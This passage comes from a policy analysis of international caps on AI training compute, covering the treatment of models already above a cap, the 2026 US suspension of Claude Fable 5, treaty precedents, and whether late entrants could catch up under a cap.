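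A ceiling can also become a target. Aguirre expects companies to respond to a limit by putting their resources into better and more varied systems of the permitted size. After the Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, the naval powers built many cruisers right at the limit. But a developer that can afford a run at the ceiling would probably have trained a model at least that large without a cap, so the ceiling does extra harm mainly if it makes runs just below it look officially safe and developers and regulators therefore test those models less carefully.

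The last difficulty is that a cap set above current training runs goes untested until a company wants to exceed it. By then the company may have spent billions of dollars on the necessary chips, and its government would have to choose between enforcing the treaty and letting the company proceed. Such a cap is also a weak signal of commitment, because it bans only what no company can yet do. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate.

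Reporting duties below the cap would give states some practice at checking compute. Under Aguirre's plan, developers of models above 10^25 FLOP would report their compute every quarter, at first as good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 such models by the end of 2026, so inspectors would have many reports to check. These checks would show whether the measurements were reliable, but they wouldn't test whether a government would stop a profitable run.

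### The hardwired pause

The working paper on a "hardwired" pause, described earlier, also relies on the size of frontier runs, although the pause would control chips instead of setting a FLOP limit. It would stop frontier training at once, so it has no headroom in the ordinary sense. But its enforcers would look mainly for runs well beyond the frontier, so it shares a high cap's main advantage.

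Fithian, a co-author of the paper, argues in the Nautilus interview that discussions of verification have to begin with the scale of violation worth worrying about. Anyone trying to advance the frontier would have to outdo Astra's training run, he says, and all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (the Spanish version of the article in Mint) that the violator would have to convince the world for a long time that its huge fleet of chips was doing something else, such as serving customers. They accept that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect.

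They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. That rate matters a great deal. Suppose Astra took 100,000 chips for five months, the middle of Fithian's range, and a violator wants a model that would take ten times as much training today, or a million such chips for five months. The table shows how many chips the same model would need later at different rates of efficiency improvement. The slowest rate is the one Cotra assumed in 2020, and the middle one is the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range.

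| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 455,000 | 269,000 | 73,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 171,000 | 53,000 | 2,800 |
| 3-fold | 37,000 | 4,100 | 17 |

*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. The hardwired pause would probably reach that point between its fifth and tenth year at the threefold rate, but would last the full decade at the slowest rate.

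The pause might slow the gains, because researchers would lose most of the chips they use to test new training methods. Eichengreen and colleagues would keep some of those chips in internationally supervised "scientific preserves" for declared research. But about half of the improvements in the catalogue of pre-training methods described earlier needed no more than eight H100s, so a researcher who kept a few old chips could keep looking for more. The plan also needs a thorough count of existing training chips, and Eichengreen and colleagues concede that countries might not sustain a pause without one.

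## What happens to models already trained above the cap

Any cap below the frontier leaves some existing models above it, and a higher cap does the same once negotiators lower it. An agreement can let those models stay in use (grandfathering) or make their owners restrict, withdraw or delete them (rollback). The 2023 treaty by Miotti and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues both set the cap at 10^24 FLOP but have opposite rules for older models.

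### The clauses in the two drafts

Under Article II of Miotti's treaty, states would ban possession and use of any system above the cap, and the article makes no exception for systems that already exist. Anyone who had downloaded such a model would have to delete it. The treaty doesn't explain how states would find the copies, how long owners would have to delete them, or who would check that they had.

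The ban would also widen over time, because the treaty expects its yearly reviews to lower the cap. Each reduction would outlaw models that people had trained legally. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model would be legal at first. Two threefold cuts would lower the cap to about 10^23 and make every copy illegal. Miotti no longer seems to press for this. In Persuasion in June 2026, he called for a ban on developing superintelligence and didn't ask anyone to withdraw an existing model.

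Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let people keep using any model that predates it, whatever its size. Further training of these models counts as post-training, which the draft caps at 10^23 FLOP per run. The right to use old models depends on membership. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and help the other members ensure it can't deploy systems above the thresholds afterwards. Members could also stop outsiders from using models over the internet.

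### How much further training the limit allows

The limit is the same for every old model, so the largest ones can do the least further training relative to their original runs. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 14% of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, 2.6% for Falcon 180B, 0.5% for GPT-4 and 0.02% for Grok 4. By the formula used earlier (six operations per parameter per token), Falcon's owner could train it on another 93 billion tokens. That is more than ten times the text of the English Wikipedia, but the original run used 3.5 trillion tokens.

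An owner could therefore keep an old model's knowledge fairly current and adapt it to particular jobs. The allowance is 4,000 times the compute of the s1 fine-tuning run, which taught an open-weight model to reason at length. But it would rule out the much larger reinforcement-learning runs that developers have recently relied on.

A limit of zero on further training would be simpler, but it would stop developers from repairing their models. When someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer may want to train the model on the cases where it failed. Inspectors also couldn't enforce a limit of zero, since training runs as small as s1's need no monitored hardware.

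The per-run limit would be stronger if the technical body added up all the training that a model and its ancestors had received since the cut-off date. A company could keep a record of this training for a closed model, but nobody could keep a complete record for an open-weight model, because anyone can make a variant and pass it on.

### Five ways to treat an old model

MIRI's draft falls between the first two options in the table.

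| Treatment | What inspectors would have to check | Who would have to comply | Effect on published models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, including unlimited further training | That each large run really continues an old model | Developers | None |
| Use without further training | That chips run models and don't train them | Everyone with enough chips to train | Enforceable only in large data centres |
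| Use through monitored services only | That owners keep the parameters secure and watch what customers do | Developers and cloud companies | Existing copies stay outside the rule |
| Withdrawal from the public | That nobody offers access, and what owners do with the model themselves | Developers, cloud companies and download sites | New downloads become harder |
| Deletion | That no copy survives anywhere | Everyone who holds a copy | Unenforceable |

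Allowing full use of models from before the agreement would defeat the cap, because an owner could go on training such a model with 10^27 FLOP as long as each run started from the old parameters.

A ban on further training is fairly easy to check at large sites because, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require slow cables between chips, so that a data centre could run models for customers but not train them. This wouldn't help with small, undeclared clusters.

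When a model is offered as a monitored service, its owner does most of the monitoring. AI companies already look for customers who are trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. An inspector can recognise training from how the chips behave, but would have to read a model's work to know what it was researching.

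Withdrawing a model from public use would hurt ordinary users the most and might do little about the danger MIRI fears most, because the owner could still use the model for AI research inside the company. To prevent that, inspectors would need access to the company's internal systems, and with that access they could supervise a public service almost as well.

Deletion is the hardest option to verify because copies are small and work as well as the original. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector could watch a company erase its servers and still not know whether an employee, a government or a thief had kept a copy.

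Arms treaties have required states to destroy weapons and factories, which are far harder to duplicate than models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and Scher and colleagues note that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The United States did not finish destroying its declared chemical weapons until 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. These precedents apply imperfectly to models, because a hidden copy is ready to use while a destroyed factory takes years to rebuild.

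### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could take a closed model out of use. The model, made by Anthropic, had two versions. The public could use Claude Fable 5, while a smaller group had access to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

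Anthropic cut off every customer because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight, barely seven hours after the order arrived. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

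Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic complied but objected to recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

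The government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls altogether, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 therefore returned under something close to the monitored-services option. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

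The order worked because Anthropic could switch off the service without visiting customers. Anthropic did not delete the parameters, so it could restore access within a day of getting permission. The order wouldn't have affected a stolen copy, or a smaller model already trained on Fable's answers. One government dealt with one company on its own territory, whereas a treaty would need China and other states to do the same with their companies, and each side to believe the other had done it.

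A general rollback would also be more disruptive than the suspension was. Companies that had built Fable into their products lost service even if all their staff were American, but they could switch to Anthropic's other models or to a competitor's. If every model above 10^24 FLOP went offline at once, the best remaining models would be about the size of Llama 3 8B.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

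Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, also known as its weights, people can download them, run the model on their own hardware and pass copies on. The developer can take the weights off its website, and states can tell download sites and cloud companies to stop offering them. Those steps would reduce casual use, but they wouldn't stop anyone who had saved a copy, and the people most determined to misuse a model are the most likely to save one.

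Running an open-weight model also wouldn't take much hardware. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so such a cluster could hold and run the whole model. Grandfathering open-weight models is therefore close to unavoidable. Scher and colleagues accept this and restrict only large amounts of further training, which an inspector might notice.

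Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, governments have roughly that long to restrict a dangerous new ability before it appears in an open-weight model, which they can't recall. A cap could lengthen that period by stopping developers from training the open-weight model that would catch up, but only if they couldn't reach the same ability while staying within the cap.

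### The case for letting old models stay

The strongest reason for grandfathering is that states could enforce it. Inspectors could look for new training runs, which occupy many chips for a long time, instead of searching for model files. People would also keep the benefits they already get from these models. Scher and colleagues treat the right to run existing models as a reason for states to join, since members could keep using their chips under supervision.

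Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could bring chips into monitored facilities by using its constitutional power to take private property for public use, with fair payment. A company that had to delete a model might ask for payment on the same grounds. At the rental prices used earlier, repeating all the runs above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026 would cost at least $4.7 billion. Governments could afford that, but the figure leaves out salaries, experiments and lost sales, and the lost sales would probably be much larger.

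Grandfathering also makes an agreement easier to accept for the companies and states with the best models, because they don't have to give those models up. But newcomers may not be able to match their advantage lawfully, so everyone else may be less willing to agree.

### The case for rollback

A cap on new training does nothing about dangers that existing models already pose, including Astra's cyberattack skills. Old models can also become more dangerous after the agreement starts, because developers can give them better tools and run more copies as they install more chips. Scher and colleagues mention that someone might discover a prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. The testing article in their draft covers only models from declared training runs, so the technical body would need a broader power to keep testing old models that nobody has trained further.

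A model already trained above the cap would be more dangerous if it could automate AI research, because it might find methods that let people train dangerous models under the cap. Developers can also use old models to train new ones, and the MIRI draft doesn't count the old model's compute toward the new model's total.

The compute needed to generate the teacher's answers would hardly limit this kind of teaching. A run of 10^24 FLOP on a model with 8 billion parameters would use about 21 trillion tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, so a teacher the size of Falcon 180B could write the whole training text with about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Roughly 240 H100s could do this in a year, and their owner could pass the work off as serving customers. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape monitoring, could write 1% of the text in about eight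 weeks. s1 learned a good deal from only 1,000 examples, and no inspector would notice a teacher writing so few.

Rollback can't stop developers from training new models on the outputs of strong existing ones, because it can't remove open-weight models. But withdrawing the best closed models would make this training less effective, since developers would have to use teacher models that are some months older.

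### Whether old models are still safe enough

The grandfathering clause rests on MIRI's judgement of existing AI in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that it didn't obviously seem capable enough for its use to bring superintelligence much closer. They didn't claim that this would last, and they warned that monitoring would get harder, or even become impossible, the longer development continued.

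MIRI's own estimates cast doubt on the clause. In 2025 it thought AI might plausibly do frontier AI research on its own in "just a couple of years", around 2027. It also imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it was proposed, between late 2026 and late 2027. By those estimates, the models the agreement would protect could include the first automated AI researchers. Governments would then also have to control how people run models, which the draft isn't designed to do.

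The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Barnett's August judgement that existing systems weren't catastrophically dangerous supports the premise, but OpenAI's later ratings and METR's reported finding about Anthropic weaken it. In Persuasion, Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The article doesn't describe the conditions, so it is hard to tell from this episode how Mythos would perform in a real attack on a well-defended network.

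MIRI's premise probably still holds for older models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, which people have used widely without any sign that they can do AI research unaided. The premise is no longer safe to assume for the few strongest closed models, especially if "dangerous" includes speeding up the development of more dangerous systems.

A treaty could leave published models alone, since nobody can recall them, and restrict the strongest closed models to monitored services, with inspectors also checking how the owners use them internally. The restrictions would bind a few companies that governments can easily find, nearly all of them American. Choosing which models to restrict is difficult. Compute is a poor guide because some models gained a lot from post-training, and capability tests would require a rival's experts to examine unreleased models. The United States would lose more than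 China, so it might ask for something in return.

### The rush before the cut-off date

Any rule that protects models trained before a certain date gives developers a reason to train as many as possible before then. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets that date as the day the agreement takes effect. If negotiations last two years and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest protected model will have taken 25 times as much compute as today's largest. Even without such a rush, the median forecast for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP rises from 2 at the end of 2026 to 27 at the end of 2028.

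The draft also seems to reward unfinished runs. A developer halfway through a run above the cap would have to stop on the day the agreement took effect, but the copy of the model saved the day before would probably count as an old model. The developer could use that copy and give it up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training. Developers would therefore have a reason to start a huge run even without time to finish it.

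Something similar happened at the Washington naval conference in 1921. The American plan would have scrapped the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted that the ship was complete. In the eventual deal, Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. The dispute over whether one ship had met the deadline left all three navies with more modern battleships than the original plan allowed.

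Negotiators can weaken the incentive by backdating the cut-off, for example to the day they announce talks. Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion and the model will earn $2 billion if there is no treaty. If a treaty protects the model, it might earn $6 billion, because nobody may train a better one. With a 25% chance of a treaty, expected earnings are:

0.75 × $2 billion + 0.25 × $6 billion = $3 billion

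If the treaty instead bans the model because it missed a backdated cut-off, the second term disappears and expected earnings fall to $1.5 billion. The prospect of a treaty then makes the run less attractive instead of more. These figures are only illustrative, but under them the company would still expect a profit unless it thought a treaty was more than 50% likely. Announcing a backdated cut-off therefore wouldn't stop training by companies that expected the talks to fail.

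The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a backdated cutoff. It opened for signature in July 1968 but recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1 January 1967. No state carried out its first test between those dates, so the backdating did not force any state to give up a weapon. An AI treaty would probably be harder to backdate, since developers release new models every few months. After two years of talks, people would depend on models that the treaty was about to ban, and some of those models would be open-weight. Backdating would then require the kind of rollback that grandfathering is meant to avoid.

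The rule would also need proof of when a developer trained a model. A release date is enough for public models, but not for models that a company has kept private. Developers could register a digital fingerprint of each model by the cut-off date. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters a single parameter. An inspector could later check the model in use against the fingerprint without having seen the model before. Negotiators could then attach a list of the registered models to the treaty, much as the Washington treaty listed ships.

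A temporary limit during the talks would deal with the problem more directly. If the United States and China each barred their companies from starting any run larger than the current record, nobody could use the talks to get ahead, and companies would have less reason to fear that a rival was doing so. The limit would need some inspection from the first day, before the treaty had inspectors. A very large run takes months on more than 100,000 chips, so intelligence agencies could watch for one at known sites, but they might mistake it for chips running models for customers. Smaller runs would be harder to detect, and developers could still train more protected models up to the size of the record.

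## Whether late entrants could catch up under a cap

A cap stops the largest training runs from growing, so developers with smaller runs can eventually match them. It does much less to reduce the incumbents' other advantages: secret methods and data, chips for running models, skilled staff, paying customers, and strong models of their own to learn from.

### Closing the gap in run size

Let E be the compute of the entrant's largest run, K the cap, and g the factor by which the entrant's runs grow each year. The entrant reaches the cap after

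t = ln(K / E) / ln(g) years

An entrant training with 10^24 FLOP and increasing that fivefold a year would reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 2.9 years. It would then be level with a leader that was already at 10^26 when the cap took effect. Without a cap, a leader growing at the same rate would have reached 10^28 by then, and the entrant would still be 100 times behind. The entrant could catch up only by growing faster than the leader. If its compute grew tenfold a year and the leader's fivefold, catching up would take 6.6 years. Both would then be training with about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, and a run of that size would cost more than $4 trillion at today's rental prices.

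The table shows how long an entrant would take to reach each of three caps. The second cap is the informal estimate of the compute used in the largest 2026 runs, and the third is ten times that. The slower growth rate, 2.5-fold, is Epoch AI's figure for AI chip sales and fits an entrant whose compute grows only as fast as the world's supply of new chips.

| Cap | From 10^24, growing 5× a year | From 10^24, growing 2.5× | From 10^25, growing 5× | From 10^25, growing 2.5× |
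|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.5 years | 7.8 years | 3.0 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 5.9 years | 10.3 years | 4.5 years | 7.8 years |

Mistral and at least three Chinese developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so the right-hand columns describe them better. A rich entrant could also go straight to training at the cap, at the risk of wasting a very expensive run.

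### Who has the chips

The most widely quoted estimate gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* repeats it without a source, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses a dataset of 500 systems, gives the same American and Chinese figures. Haag's Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025), used Epoch's data up to July 2025 and found shares of 74%, 14% and 4.8%. Haag warns that the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and that Chinese figures are unreliable.

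A newer estimate is lower for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at about 5% now, 8% in 2028 and just over 5% in 2031. China's share understates the compute its developers can use because, as Epoch AI points out, American rules generally let them rent chips in other countries.

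Under a cap, these shares matter less than the absolute number of chips, because every developer is aiming for the same fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), and that this was roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. On the assumptions used throughout, a 100-day run at 10^26 FLOP would need 0.6% of that stock, and a run at 1.3 × 10^27 about 7.5%. A run at 1.3 × 10^28 would need three-quarters of it, which is implausible because the chips are of many kinds, sit in many places and are mostly needed for other work.

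Europe could also reach the middle level if its plans hold. The EU intends to build five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and to cover about a third of the capital cost from a €20 billion fund. One site would finish a 10^26 run in 12 days and a run of 1.3 × 10^27 in about five months. The think tank interface doubts that more chips would be enough, and questions the plan's apparent assumption that Europe has fallen short in AI mainly because it lacks compute. Europe also lags in private investment. By Haag's figures, American companies attracted more than $470 billion of private AI investment between 2013 and 2024, while companies in EU countries attracted about $50 billion.

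### How far behind the followers are

The usual measure of how quickly followers catch up is the open-weight lag, the time by which the best models with published weights trail the best closed ones. Several groups have measured this lag or something close to it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects measurements based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not access. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an analysis by the British government's AI institute.

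| Comparison | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same comparison (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, general ability (CAISI) | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber ability (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The same comparison (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

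Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period came from the United States.

The shorter estimates of the lag probably understate how far behind the followers are. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it only matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The latest Chinese claims therefore warrant caution. In May 2026 Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot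 released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). NDTV reports that Alibaba itself ranks its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 Max second only to Fable 5.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability). The figures above all measure the backward-looking gap, whereas catching up under a cap depends on the forward-looking one. If followers kept up their pace after a cap froze the frontier, they would match the last frontier models within about a year. But part of their pace comes from making their own training runs larger, which a low cap would forbid.

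### The gaps a cap leaves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't make up the difference by being more efficient. The essay is about a world without a cap, but its reasoning also applies to the parts of the competition that a cap doesn't affect.

Secret methods leak, but slowly. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Copying takes time even when the method is known, since a new training run may last three months. The leaders can also copy what their rivals publish. They are better placed to discover new methods because they have more compute, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. A cap on the size of training runs would not restrict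 small experiments and would free some of the leaders' chips to run more of them, so the gap in methods could widen while the gap in run size closes. The cap would also help late entrants, however, by denying the leaders the extra benefit that inventions like the transformer bring to larger runs.

Data are harder to assess because developers publish little about them. A company with hundreds of millions of users learns which answers people find useful, and a newcomer has to buy or generate a substitute for that feedback.

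Researchers tend to go where the money and chips are. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that this is a twofold difference after adjusting for prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Once a cap prevents companies from making progress through larger training runs, good researchers should be worth more to them, and the incumbents can pay the most.

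Capacity for running models may be the most durable advantage. More chips let a company serve more customers, let its models reason for longer, and put more copies to work on AI research. If the United States has seven times China's compute, it can run about seven times as many copies of a model of the same size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only a limit on running speed or on chips would narrow this gap, and a speed limit as loose as Aguirre's would rarely do so.

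China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The same page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run at 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, which is roughly what Anthropic spends in a day. In late 2025 every dedicated model developer apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mistral, was earning less than $1 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Such a company could pay for a run at 10^26 FLOP, but it could hardly pay for one at 1.3 × 10^27 without outside investors, and it would need a state or a very rich parent company to pay for one at 1.3 × 10^28.

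A cap helps late entrants, who already compete on price. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Today incumbents can respond to cheap rivals by releasing a better model every few months. If a cap stops them from doing so, customers have less reason to pay their prices, although incumbents might keep those customers with better tools and faster service.

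### Learning from the incumbents' models

A late entrant's best shortcut is access to a stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that training on a leader's outputs makes a follower's compute go several times further, but less than tenfold, with a much larger gain on narrow skills. This takes little text, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of what DeepSeek-R1 can do. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's outputs, may have collected 100 billion.

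The size of a student model limits what it can learn from a stronger one, which matters under a low cap. Small models can copy a skill that a test measures, but they have more trouble holding broad knowledge. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

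Incumbents can also make it harder to catch up by offering their strongest models only to selected customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done with some cyber abilities. The lag is six or seven months in cyber ability, compared with four in general ability. Restricted access may be part of the reason, but there are other explanations, such as the cost of building good training exercises for hacking.

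### How the level and the treatment of old models combine

Whether an entrant can match an incumbent depends on how high the cap is and what happens to models that already exceed it. The table uses a low cap of 10^24 FLOP and a high cap of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

| | Old models stay in use | Owners must withdraw old models |
|---|---|---|
| Cap below the frontier | Nobody can train an equal to the incumbents' models. Entrants can use the published ones. | Near parity in model size. Incumbents keep their methods, staff, chips and customers. |
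| Cap above the frontier | Entrants can match today's largest runs and keep growing, if they can pay. | The same at first, because no model exceeds the cap. A later cut would create something to withdraw. |

In the top left cell, entrants would stay a fixed distance behind the incumbents. The best model an entrant could lawfully use would be the strongest open-weight model published before the cut-off date. In the first months of 2026, the strongest open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The incumbents couldn't train successors either, so their models would age. China would be behind the United States but ahead of almost everyone else, since its developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

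The lead in that cell lasts only as long as methods don't improve. By the earlier estimates, without effective limits on research, entrants could match the largest 2026 models in roughly two to six and a half years while staying under the cap.

In theory, the top right cell is the best for newcomers. A run at 10^24 costs about a million dollars, so hundreds of companies and universities could train at the limit. But this advantage depends on a withdrawal of existing models that nobody can fully enforce. Anyone who had kept a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would have a better model than any a law-abiding entrant could train, and a former incumbent could still hold billions of tokens written by its old model.

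Under a high cap, late entrants could still catch up, but it would be expensive. A run at the limit would cost about $13 billion at today's prices. The leaders would reach the limit in about a year and a half, and an entrant starting from 10^25 FLOP would reach it in four and a half years if its spending grew fast enough. In the roughly three years between, the leaders could use their larger runs to build a lead in methods and customers.

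A cap set at the frontier partly avoids both problems. No existing model exceeds it, so drafters needn't choose between grandfathering and rollback, and incumbents can't move on to larger runs. An entrant at 10^25 FLOP would reach 1.3 × 10^27 in about three years for $1.3 billion, and either China's existing chips or a single European gigafactory could handle the run. On run size alone, this level gives entrants the best chance of matching the incumbents' best models. But to set the cap there, negotiators would have to know where the frontier was, and developers keep that secret.

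### Export controls and limits on research

Export controls could also stop entrants from catching up at any of these levels. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would have trouble replacing the chips it couldn't import. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

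Whether export controls could keep a country below the cap depends on where it is set. At 10^24 FLOP, a 100-day training run takes 116 H100s, and no export control will keep that many from a determined state. At 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, it takes about 1.5 million, so controls could keep China below the cap for years. Wherever the cap is set, controls would limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies could run and how many experiments they could do.

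Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, export controls would mainly target states outside the agreement, while members could be offered access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That would make joining the surest way for a small country to get computing capacity. The draft estimates that, without controls, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped.

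If the cap came with limits on research, an entrant that tried to rediscover an incumbent's secret training method could be doing forbidden research. The incumbent couldn't use the method in a monitored run either, unless the technical body put it on the approved list, and a public list would reveal the method to every entrant. But the incumbent's old models would already have benefited from it. If those models were grandfathered, strict research limits would preserve the lead that existed when the limits began. Looser limits would let entrants catch up, but would also let everyone get closer to the dangers the cap is meant to prevent.

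### What would show the lead persisting or eroding

Once a cap froze the frontier, lag in months would no longer be a good measure of how far behind an entrant was. If an entrant matched the best pre-cap model two years after the cut-off, its backward-looking lag would be 24 months, because the leader had that ability two years earlier, but the gap in ability would be zero. Observers should instead measure the gap in index points, and on private tests, given how differently DeepSeek's model performed on its developer's benchmarks and on CAISI's.

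The most informative test would compare an entrant's new model with an incumbent's new model, both trained with compute at the cap. If the entrant's model does as well, the entrant has closed the gap in methods and data. If its models still do worse a year or two after it reaches the cap, the incumbent's lead came from more than compute.

History suggests that followers catch up when the leaders make no new advances. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that in each, a leading laboratory jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. A cap might make these jumps rarer, which should let late entrants catch up. But some jumps don't need larger training runs, as the first reasoning models showed.

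Some evidence on whether late entrants could catch up is available before any agreement. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories has stayed roughly constant and that this explains the steady lag in ability, and it expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. If the lag in ability grew along with the compute gap, that would suggest that followers depend more on chips than on copying, and a cap would help them more. If the lag grew when the leaders restricted access to their models, that would suggest that followers depend on distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, and a cap would do little for entrants who had lost that access.

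## Whether a cap would be unfair to those who arrive late

Whether or not late entrants could catch up, they have grounds to complain about the terms. Under MIRI's draft agreement, OpenAI could keep selling Astra, while a developer in India or Brazil could not train even a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. To train a smaller one, the Indian developer would need American and Chinese approval, and the agreement's technical body would pass information about the run to both governments. To move AI chips into India, it would need the technical body's approval, which either government could veto. The companies and states that created the danger would keep what they gained from it and decide what everyone else may do.

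Late entrants are worse off under a cap because the leaders keep their old models and control everyone else's training. The limit on new training doesn't cause this unfairness, since OpenAI couldn't train another Astra either.

### States and firms

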